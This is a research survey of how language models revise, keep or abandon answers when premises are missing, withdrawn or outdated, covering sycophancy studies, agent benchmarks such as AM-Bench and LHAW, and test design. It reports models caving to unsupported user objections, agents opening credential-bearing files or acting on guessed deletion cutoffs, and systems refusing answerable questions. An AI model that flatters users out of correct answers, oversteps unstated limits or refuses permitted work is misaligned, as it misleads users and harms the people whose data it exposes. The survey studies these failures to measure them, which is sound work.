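After training, all five models chose the right candidate at least 98.8% of the time. But the right candidate after a withdrawal is always the one with the highest score, so a model could learn to look only for that. This would explain why so little carried over to the other tasks. Transfer was also uneven: on FOLIO answers that should stay the same, Gemma 3 4B improved by 23.4 points after training on candidates, while Llama 3.1 8B fell by 10.8.

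Training one model on all four tasks in turn improved its performance across them, though accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes fell. Mixing examples from earlier tasks into later training prevented most of these losses. However, nobody has yet shown that the trained model generally checks what support a conclusion still has.

### Why models cling in one test and let go in another

Models that abandon a good answer when one premise disappears seem hard to square with models that keep a bad answer when a new premise contradicts it. But the same model can do both. When answering directly, Qwen3-4B got every candidate right when the choice should change, and only 29.2% when it should stay. On ProofWriter, it got 15.4% right when the answer should change and 49.0% when it should stay. (Some of the ProofWriter errors may be switches from "true" to "false", so the 15.4% does not measure clinging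 alone.)

Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, found similar behaviour in the same model. The test adds, removes or replaces one premise in a problem from FOLIO or ProofWriter and asks the question again. When their first answer was right but the new premises called for a different one, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B each kept the old answer 60% of the time. Neither model answered correctly on any problem where a supporting premise was removed. Phi-4-mini, also a small model, got two-thirds of these problems right. The even smaller Qwen3-0.6B got them all right, but only because it answered "uncertain" every time after the premises changed. Each model was tested on 20 to 30 problems, so the percentages are rough.

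The way each test announces the change probably matters too. Dhanda shows the model a revised list of premises, so the model has to notice that a sentence is missing. Park and colleagues tell the model which sentence they are withdrawing and repeat the question, which in ordinary conversation often means the speaker expects a different answer. Sadhu and colleagues add new facts one after another without suggesting that the earlier answer is doubtful, and GPT-5.1 often kept that answer. None of these studies varied the announcement while keeping the problem the same, so this explanation is still a guess.

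In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) produced both tendencies under one set of conditions. Gemma 3 12B, now an old model, chose between two latitudes for a city. It then received advice presented as coming from another model, along with that model's stated accuracy. The researchers either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced it with "xx".

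Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing its first answer made the model more likely to keep it, although that answer contained no new information about the city.

Disagreement also had too much influence. Suppose a model is 80% confident and a source that is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the confidence should fall to

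(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

so the model should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not at any confidence below 96%. Even advice that was right 50% of the time, which is worthless when there are two options, usually made it switch if its confidence was below 77%. Overall, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount.

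An ideal reasoner cannot predict which way its confidence will move next, because if it expected to go from 70% to 80%, it should be at 80% already. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this rule to measure what it calls belief entrenchment, a systematic drift towards the view a model already holds. A model also breaks the rule, in the opposite direction, if its confidence reliably falls whenever somebody objects, regardless of the objection's merit.

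### Objections that carry no new premise

When a user asks "Are you sure?", they haven't retracted any information or added any about the subject, so the premises behind the answer are unchanged. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews studies from 2023 and 2024 in which this question still made chat models drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. Researchers call the tendency to go along with a user's apparent beliefs or wishes sycophancy.

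Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four much newer models, Terra and Luna from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence backing a plausible wrong option. The sentence gave no argument but attributed the option to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or some other source. In other cases, a lookup tool returned the wrong option. The support for the wrong option came either with the question or after the model had answered, in which case the user's challenge began with "Are you sure?"

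The models followed false claims from every source. Unsupported claims from the user had more effect than those from a friend, but claims from experts and reference works had far more effect than either. When the user and a professor backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided with the professor more often. Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answers, leaving no user to please, made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly treating the user's opinion as evidence and giving it too much weight.

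Making a model less sycophantic could also make it worse at accepting corrections. Researchers compared how often models adopted an answer from the user and from a credible source. On half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user or source gave the right answer. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the credible source's 98% of the time. For Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Even if every answer Opus 5 adopted from the credible source had corrected a mistake, it would have accepted only about half of the corrections it was offered.

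A model that is nearly certain of an answer may be right to keep it even when a professor disagrees, so comparisons between models do not prove that firmer models are also more stubborn. Within a single model, however, system prompts that discouraged agreeing with the user also made it less likely to follow credible sources. In two small open models, switching off 1,000 internal weights that supported sycophancy also reduced the effect of good corrections. The frontier models had to reply with a single letter, so these results are weak evidence of how they behave when they can reason first.

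A model that gives in to a user may say "it's hard to say" instead of agreeing, which still deprives the user of a correct answer for no good reason. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) separates answers that change from correct to the user's mistake from those that change from correct to uncertain. For DeepSeek without reasoning, the rate was 12.1% for the first kind and 18.4% for the second. With reasoning, all three models in the study moved from correct to uncertain less often.

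### When disagreement is evidence

An objection is evidence that an answer is wrong if the person is more likely to object to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a dose, and the owner questions 60% of wrong doses but only 10% of right ones. After a challenge, the agent's confidence should fall to

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.6.

If the owner asks "Are you sure?" after every answer, the agent's confidence should stay at 90%. An agent rarely knows how often a person questions right and wrong answers, but it can consider what the person is likely to know. An owner who says "No, she weighs 10 kg" has supplied a new premise about something they know better than the agent does. If the owner says that 5 × 12 is not 60, the agent has reason to redo the calculation, but no reason to change its answer if it gets 60 again.

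Shapira and colleagues judge an agent's change of mind by the support available at the time, not by the outcome, because good evidence can favour a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can turn out to be true. An agent that gives up a sound calculation because the owner seems annoyed has made a mistake, even if the scale later proves to be broken.

Repeating an objection adds little, just as a news report copied from another adds little to the original. If a pet owner says twice that a 60 mg dose sounds like too much but gives no reason, the agent can keep its answer and ask why. If the owner then replies that the last vet prescribed half as much, the agent has a new premise to consider.

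## Missing and outdated information in long conversations and tool-using tasks

An agent with tools can look for a missing premise itself, but it can also act on a guess. Suppose someone asks an agent to "delete the old customer records" without saying how old. The agent may assume a cutoff of two years and delete the records. Nothing in the database will show that the cutoff was a guess, and any later report on the remaining customers will depend on it.

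*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions with the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers in these sessions rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined their requests as they went.

### Searching, asking or proceeding

In the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), agents typically began by reading and searching files, then edited them.

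Searching first makes sense when it is cheap and likely to work. Suppose a question costs c, a search costs s, and the search finds the premise with probability f. An agent that searches first and asks only if the search fails pays s + (1 − f)c on average. This is less than c, the cost of asking straight away, when

s < f × c.

If a search for the company's retention policy keeps the user waiting 10 seconds and a question takes 60 seconds of their time, searching first saves time on average when the chance of finding the policy is above one in six. At a 50% chance, searching first takes the user an average of 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 seconds, because the agent still has to ask half the time. The agent can then use the rule for when to ask to compare this time with the expected loss from proceeding on an assumption.

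Some premises, such as what the user wants or will permit, are not in any file. A search can also return a policy that the company has since replaced. An agent that assumes the policy is current will be wrong without realising that it guessed.

A good time to check with the user is just before the first step that depends on the missing premise and would be hard to undo. An agent that asks at the very start may not yet know which details matter, and one that waits too long may have to redo many steps. In this case, the agent could list the records more than two years old, report how many there are, and ask whether to delete them. The user can then correct the cutoff in a few words, whereas after the deletion they may have to restore a backup, if they have one.

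Such checks need not interrupt people often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent making 100 calls would take less than one irreversible action on average, though some kinds of work will involve many more. (Claude, Anthropic's model, made these classifications.)

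### Removing part of a task

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tests how different kinds of missing or ambiguous information affect an agent's work. Its 48 tasks, adapted from two existing benchmarks, include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and scheduling meetings. Each task has a complete version and six others, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The context includes which data to use and how to submit the result, and the constraints include which tools and files are off limits.

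The researchers paired five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) with four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). Each pair attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds if the agent completes the task and complies with all the constraints in the complete version, including any that its own version leaves out. The table gives percentages, except for tokens. The last column gives the estimated rise in the success rate, in percentage points, if somebody answered the agents' questions.

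| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Tokens (thousands) | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 106.9 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 126.7 | +6.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 119.5 | +24.1 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 181.1 | +6.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 166.0 | +9.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 125.9 | +3.1 |
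| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 138.1 | +3.2 |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0, so agents usually finished the task but broke a rule, which a check of the finished work alone would mostly miss. The paper associates unclear context mainly with higher token use, but it also lowered completion by 51.3 points, nearly as much as unclear goals.

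An agent can fail to complete a task without making a mistake. In the complete version of one task, the agent has to count the lines in a file. The version with no goal includes the file's location and some restrictions, but no instruction for what to do with the file. The sensible response is to ask, but nobody answered agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that asked and waited would fail.

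Models that did well on complete tasks did not always do well on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates on complete tasks, but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models on average across the other versions. Switching the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on incomplete tasks by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

### Breaking a rule that nobody stated

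One question about the compliance figures is whether an agent is at fault for breaking a rule it was never given. In one AM-Bench task, the agent has to find times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. The complete version forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the packet tool's description warns that the tool exposes protected credentials. The version with missing constraints omits both the prohibition and the warning. It also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful" before finishing.

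An agent that opens the packet is following this instruction, but it still fails the compliance check. The guidelines for constructing these versions allow such invitations, so other tasks may contain them too. The success rate of zero is therefore poor evidence that agents have bad judgement. A fairer test would remove the prohibition and keep the warning in the tool's description, without inviting the agent to open the packet.

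Fault depends on what the agent could have known. A new employee told to use anything helpful would not deserve blame for opening a file called "validation packet". They might deserve blame for opening one called "Anna's passwords", even if nobody had mentioned passwords, because people normally presume passwords are private. The version of the meeting task with ambiguous constraints lies between these cases. Its instructions forbid the agent to retrieve "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", but describe the packet as something used to complete the submission. The agent has a reason to be careful and could ask, so it bears more of the blame, though nothing marks the packet as clearly secret until the agent opens it.

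A credential leak harms the customer whether or not the agent was at fault, and AM-Bench's compliance score is useful as a measure of such harm. Users can reduce the harm by stating their rules, and developers can have the harness block forbidden tools. An agent can also treat missing permission as a refusal when an action would expose private data, but take harmless actions without explicit permission so that it doesn't have to ask before opening every file.

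### How much asking helps

Huang, Li and colleagues estimated the gains in the table without simulating any replies. Whenever an agent asked for information or permission, they replaced the run's score with the average score of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. For example, if an agent asked a question and failed, but the same model and harness succeeded in two of three runs on the complete version, the run's score rose from 0 to 0.67.

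This assumes that the reply supplies everything missing, even if the agent asked about only one detail. In MT-InfoSeek, described earlier, models often asked for only part of what they needed, so the real gains could be smaller. Even so, the estimates for missing constraints are low. No run with missing constraints had succeeded, so the 3.2-point gain implies agents asked questions in only about 4% of these runs. An agent is unlikely to ask about a rule if nothing suggests it exists.

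The estimated gains varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, with standard deviations of 4.3 and 2.2 points. Much of the variation between harnesses comes from NullClaw. Agents using it asked in 26.6% of incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. A harness can therefore change how often a model asks, but four harnesses are too few to show that harnesses generally matter more than models.

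Pu, Lee and colleagues measured the gains directly in *LHAW* (February 2026), using models that are now fairly old. They took tasks from MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair. A language model identified pieces of information in each task and removed one or two. The researchers then ran agents on the altered tasks and sorted the tasks by outcome. Of the 285 final tasks, agents always failed 121, got varying results on 94, and reliably worked around the gap in 70.

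In some runs, agents could question a simulated user who knew the removed information. The table gives the percentage of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three attempts.

| Benchmark and model | Complete | Incomplete | Incomplete, can ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 | 32 | 39 | 48 |
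| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 | 62 | 34 | 40 | 87 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0 |

The fall from the first column of results to the second partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks, since they deliberately included many on which agents had failed. The effect of being able to ask is more informative. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked often and gained 22 points, while Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash seldom or never asked and gained nothing. (GPT-5.2's 91% is higher than its score on complete tasks because some of those tasks have several incomplete versions, so the two columns weight them differently.)

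Asking more often did not always bring a much larger gain. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked questions in nearly every run but gained only one point more than Opus 4.5. An automatic judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked any, and too few questions in 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

Telling a model how available the user was changed how often it asked questions. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and the average share of each task it completed rose by 25.6 points. When they told it that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions, fewer than half as many, and the average share rose by 16.7 points, about two-thirds as much.

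Pu and colleagues also suggest that a vague phrase such as "the file" can be harder for an agent than a missing one, because the agent confidently picks a file instead of noticing the gap. In AM-Bench, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, but the agents received no replies. With the estimated gains included, success is 36.6% for missing goals and 31.6% for ambiguous ones, so a missing goal may do less harm than an ambiguous one when somebody can supply the information.

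### Which details to ask for

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) studied which missing details matter most when an agent repairs software. They read experts' notes on 112 poorly specified bug reports and found six kinds of missing information, such as error messages, the expected behaviour, and guidance on the repair. They then had GPT-5 rewrite 500 reports with some of this information removed. An agent using the open-weight model Seed OSS 36B solved 23.7% of a sample of 700 rewrites, compared with 43.8% for the originals.

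The researchers trained a statistical model to predict success from the kinds of information a report contained. They compared these kinds using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs by averaging the effect of adding each input to different combinations of the others. Error information had the largest average effect, at 0.183, followed by guidance on the repair at 0.098 and expected behaviour at 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so this order is only suggestive.

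The paper's figures for how often people leave out each kind of detail conflict. In its text, error information is missing from 33% of the poorly specified reports and expected behaviour from 65%, but in its table the two numbers are swapped. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most useful, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the details people most often leave out are not the ones that matter most.

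A useful question must also be one the user can answer. Someone reporting a bug can usually copy an error message or look up a version number, but probably doesn't know the order in which the program runs its internal components. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model called CLARITI to ask about important details that users were likely to know. In a test on 250 incomplete reports, a repair agent solved 22.4% without questions, 35.6% with an average of 5.1 questions from GPT-5, and 36.8% with an average of 3.0 from CLARITI. With the complete reports, it solved 41.6%.

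Another way to find useful questions is to generate several programs from the same request and look for cases where they behave differently. This resembles the completion check, because each program fills in the missing details in its own way. *CONTRA* (2026) found that an earlier method of this kind asked many unnecessary questions, while agents left to decide for themselves often missed necessary ones. Its own method, which filters the questions, balanced the two errors best for all four coding agents tested.

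### Instructions that arrive over several turns

A user may supply every premise but spread them over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then adds that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will probably say three hours. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so Jay gains only 20 − 8 = 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours.

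The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task. Average performance was 39% lower when the instructions arrived in pieces than when they arrived all at once. When the models received all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95% of their performance, so the rewording of the instructions explains little of the loss. The test was lenient in that a model could answer several times and, on tasks with a single right answer, needed to be right only once.

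Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Over ten attempts at each task, the models' best results fell by 16% on average, while the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. In the conversations, models tended to offer a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their earlier answers when new information arrived, which may explain the inconsistency. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

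Repeating the user's messages recovered only part of the drop in score. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with complete instructions and 59.1% with instructions in pieces. The lower score rose to 65.3% when every new message repeated all the earlier pieces. It rose to 76.6% when a single summary came at the end instead, but in a real conversation an agent can't know which message will be the last.

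Later models have the same problem to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team found an average loss of 33% for models from GPT-5 onward, though some lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports losses of at least 31% in models without special training. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a loss with every document-retrieval method it tested.

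Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether models' own earlier replies cause the loss. Splitting the instructions lowered average scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the least affected of five models, and by 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, the most affected. The researchers then replaced every earlier reply in the conversations with "Acknowledged" and had each model write its final answer again.

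Deleting the model's earlier replies raised the average score by only 0.027. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to other software but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work. On tasks marked right or wrong, the change corrected 51% of the failures but made 15% of the successes fail. Earlier replies can clearly mislead a model, but a harness that deletes them all will also delete information the model needs.

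### Memories that have gone out of date

Many agents store facts about a user and retrieve them weeks or months later, when they may no longer be true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when a later remark makes a stored fact out of date without directly contradicting it. For example, a user who lives in Seattle might mention signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In harder cases, the remark is about a different subject. If a user who cycles to work mentions breaking a leg playing basketball, the model has to infer that they will not be cycling for a while.

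STALE has 400 of these cases, in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, each with three tests. The direct test is a question about whether the old fact is still true. The second is a request that assumes it is, such as for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is a practical request, such as for a commuting plan, that doesn't mention the old fact or the new one. Each cell of the table gives two percentages of correct answers, the first for cases where the new remark concerns the same fact and the second for cases where the model has to infer the effect on a different fact.

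| System | Direct question | False assumption | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 4 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 2 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 53 / 22 | 1 / 1 | 24 / 8 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

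Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B often recognised that a fact was out of date when asked, but still used it when a request assumed it was still true. The same gap between detection and action appears when models notice a missing premise but answer anyway.

However, the expected answers are sometimes too strict. The user asks for a bicycle maintenance plan after mentioning the broken leg, which could mean that the leg has healed. The best reply would mention the injury and ask whether it has healed. In another case, a user who was used to life in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The benchmark's expected answer is that they no longer live in Portland, but they might be on holiday.

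For the direct questions, LightMem, a system for storing and retrieving memories, retrieved the new information in 77.5% of cases, but GPT-4o-mini still answered wrongly in 56.1% of the cases where it was retrieved. When new information arrived, LightMem often retrieved the old memory it affected, but marked only 3.3% of these memories as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM to make this decision when new information arrives. It looks for old memories that the information could affect, including ones on other subjects, and keeps each one, replaces it, marks it as out of date or marks the current fact as unknown. This is roughly what a truth maintenance system does for conclusions. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mainly through gains on the direct questions and false assumptions. On practical requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM did worse than Gemini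 3.1 Pro without a memory system. The dates of memories also matter, because the user with the broken leg will probably want cycling advice again in a few months.

### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic reported that in 500,000 sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, which cites figures from Anthropic's chart, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

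Claude also classified the reasons for a sample of these stops. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%. It stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests in 13%, to ask for passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%.

These figures do not show whether Claude Code asked at the right times. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary, and that features such as a planning mode may have affected the results. The data also omit cases where the agent should have asked but did not. Users' reasons for interrupting are rough evidence of such cases. 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and some of these users were probably providing a premise that the agent had failed to ask for.

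Users also reviewed fewer actions in advance as they gained experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. An interruption can stop an agent that is heading in the wrong direction, but it may come too late to stop a command that deletes data.

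## How to test for both abilities

A good test checks whether an agent can tell if the premises settle a question, and whether it changes its answer only when a new premise requires it. The test's designer controls the premises and so knows the right response in advance, whereas in records of real use nobody has marked which requests lacked a premise.

### One problem in ten versions

The following questions are invented for illustration. A dog needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks whether one 50 mg tablet is enough for a dose. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". The prompt also includes the rule that the clinic's scale is right if it disagrees with the owner's.

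In the complete version, the home scale reads 12 kg. The dose is 60 mg, so the answer is "no". Replacing the reading with a range of 11 to 14 kg makes the information incomplete, but the answer is still "no". If the range is 8 to 14 kg instead, the answer can't be determined. If the home scale then reads 12 kg, the answer is "no" again, and if the clinic's scale later reads 9 kg, the answer changes to "yes". In the last version, both scales read 12 kg and the home scale turns out to be broken, but the clinic's reading still supports "no".

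Each version needs to be paired with one that looks much the same but requires a different response. The open version and the settled range already form one such pair, and the table adds the counterparts for the other versions.

| Condition | Version A | Answer | Version B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight given or omitted | Home scale reads 12 kg | No | No weight given | Can't tell |
| Range of weights | 11 to 14 kg | No | 8 to 14 kg | Can't tell |
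| Open, then a new fact | 8 to 14 kg, then home scale reads 12 kg | No | 8 to 14 kg, then "her coat is brown" | Can't tell |
| Settled, then a second reading | Home scale reads 12 kg, then clinic's reads 9 kg | Yes | Home scale reads 12 kg, then clinic's reads 13 kg | No |
| Reading withdrawn | Both scales read 12 kg, then home scale proves broken | No | Only home scale reads 12 kg, then it proves broken | Can't tell |

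A short program can work out every answer. It keeps a list of current premises, deletes any that the owner withdraws, and ignores the home reading if the clinic's differs. It then finds the lowest and highest weights that the remaining premises allow. The answer is "yes" if the highest is 10 kg or less, "no" if the lowest is above 10 kg, and "can't tell" otherwise. For problems made of logical rules, a solver can do the same job.

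Deleting several premises at once requires a further check, because some of them may not matter. Suppose a drug is unsafe only for pregnant dogs, and the designer deletes both the dog's sex and its pregnancy status. Once the model learns whether the dog is pregnant, knowing the dog's sex adds nothing. To catch such cases, Huang and colleagues list every combination of the missing values and discard the impossible ones, such as a pregnant male. They reject the problem unless each missing fact can change the answer while the others stay the same.

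### Three strategies that should fail

Three hypothetical models each have a simple fault. The first always gives a definite answer. It uses any readings correctly, but assumes that the dog weighs 12 kg whenever the information given doesn't settle the question. The second always replies "can't tell". The third gets every first answer right but changes it after any update. If the update calls for a new answer, it chooses the right one.

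| Strategy | Version A correct | Version B correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Always abstain | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Always change | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The first model would get a perfect score on a test containing only the A versions, and the second would get one on a test containing only open questions. Watanabe and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for including few cases where abstaining would be wrong, since such benchmarks measure how readily a model abstains, not whether it abstains only when it should. The third model fails all three pairs that include an update, as would any model that never changed its first answer.

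The ranking of systems can depend on how many unanswerable questions the test designer includes. In *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, one system refused all ten unanswerable questions in each run, but also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. Another system led it by 0.14 points on the answerable questions. Each answer earned 0 to 2 points, so the ten unanswerable questions could move a system's average by up to 0.2, which is more than that lead.

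The remedy is to give credit only when a model gets both versions of a question right, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does for questions about images. The study also approves a change to a model only with statistical evidence that abstention has improved and that ordinary accuracy has fallen by less than one percentage point, so a model cannot pass by abstaining more often on everything.

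Paired scores are strict, so they should be reported with the separate scores. A model that gets 90% of each version right and makes independent errors gets only 81% of pairs right. An overall abstention rate is much less useful. If 30 of 100 questions are unanswerable, a model that abstains on those 30 has the same rate as one that abstains on 30 answerable questions. *Twin Worlds* (2026) instead counts five outcomes: three for answerable questions (right answer, wrong answer, abstention) and two for unanswerable ones (answer, abstention).

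Questions about the same case, such as ten questions about one dog, form a family and are not independent evidence. A benchmark therefore needs many families, and its margins of error should come from resampling whole families. The families should also vary in size. In Watanabe and colleagues' test, accuracy on open cases was 32% for scoring systems with more than five items and 59% for the others.

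### Five separate measurements

A model that gives a wrong answer to an open question may have failed at any of several steps, so each step needs its own measurement.

- Detecting the gap: ask whether the premises settle the question, and include settled versions to count false alarms.
- Naming it: compare the facts the model says are missing with those that would settle the question. For partial credit, divide the number of facts on both lists by the number on either. If only the weight is missing and the model names weight and age, it scores 1/2.
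- Acting on it: ask the original question with no hint that anything is missing, and see whether the reply abstains, asks or gives a conditional answer.
- Obtaining the premise: let the model ask or search, then run the labelling program on what it has collected.
- Using the premise: supply it, whether or not the model asked for it, and check the answer.

Another way to find the weak step is to replace one step with a perfect version and measure how much the results improve. Kamiński and colleagues did this with four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, in conversations where a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece. At each turn, a classifier used the model's hidden states to decide whether the model should answer or ask a question. Replacing the classifier's decisions with the correct ones raised the success rate by at most 8 percentage points, so better detection would have helped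 little. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 72% of the time with the correct decisions and 76% of the time when the researchers did not intervene.

Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem is mostly in how models use the user's replies. The labels may also be part of the problem. When models kept asking until the user had nothing left to reveal, all four scored 4 to 10 points higher than with the supposedly perfect decisions. They may have benefited from details that were labelled unnecessary.

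### Threats to validity

A question's wording can reveal that it is unanswerable. Kamiński and colleagues, like Wagner, checked for this with a classifier given only the words of each question. On two collections whose answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, it scored an AUROC of 0.94. On two collections of closely matched pairs, it scored 0.24 and 0.48. A score far below 0.5 probably means that the classifier learned the wording of one question in a pair and gave the other the same label. Designers should run such a classifier on their own questions before testing any model.

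Testers can make each unanswerable question by deleting one sentence from an answerable one, as *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) does with language puzzles. This removes most differences in wording, but the shorter text can still be a clue that the question is unanswerable, so it is better to replace the deleted sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length. *MIRAGE* (2026) keeps the topic, local cues and answer format the same in both versions, and records whether a filename or template might suggest the answer. Du and Hu used 800 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair taken from the same paragraph.

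A message's position in a conversation can also be a clue. If the last message always supplies the missing premise, a model can learn to wait for it without understanding the problem. In 21% of their conversations, Kamiński and colleagues supplied everything early, but a message's relative position alone still predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.93. More conversations should continue with irrelevant messages after the question is settled.

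A model can also answer correctly by guessing. Qwen3-30B got 58% to 69% of MediQ cases right from the opening description alone and 86% to 91% right with the full description, so a model could earn most of the full-description score without asking any questions. Researchers should report the opening-only score as a baseline. Like Huang and colleagues, they should also check whether the model obtained enough information, and give the same opening several different endings. If the hidden weight is 9 kg in half of the tests and 12 kg in the other half, a model that always assumes 12 kg is right only half the time.

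Models may already know facts that the designer has removed. Kirichenko and colleagues left a set of web-search questions out of AbstentionBench because many could be answered without the passage meant to contain the answer. They also note that the Tülu models were trained on part of one of the benchmark's datasets. Invented names and newly generated problems avoid both difficulties. Sadhu and colleagues generated 20 new sets of questions from DeReLab, and the eight models they tested scored about the same on each set. Sometimes a designer must instead check that a model has the knowledge a test requires, as Watanabe and colleagues did by testing whether each model knew the scoring rules.

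The model that grades the responses also makes mistakes. AbstentionBench's judge agreed with people 88% of the time. It flagged 83% of the responses that people considered abstentions, and people agreed with 86% of its flags. These figures imply that it also flagged about 9% of ordinary answers. A model that never abstained would therefore have a measured abstention rate of about 9%, and one that always abstained would have a rate of about 83%. The judge's prompt also included the label for whether the model should abstain, which could bias its verdicts.

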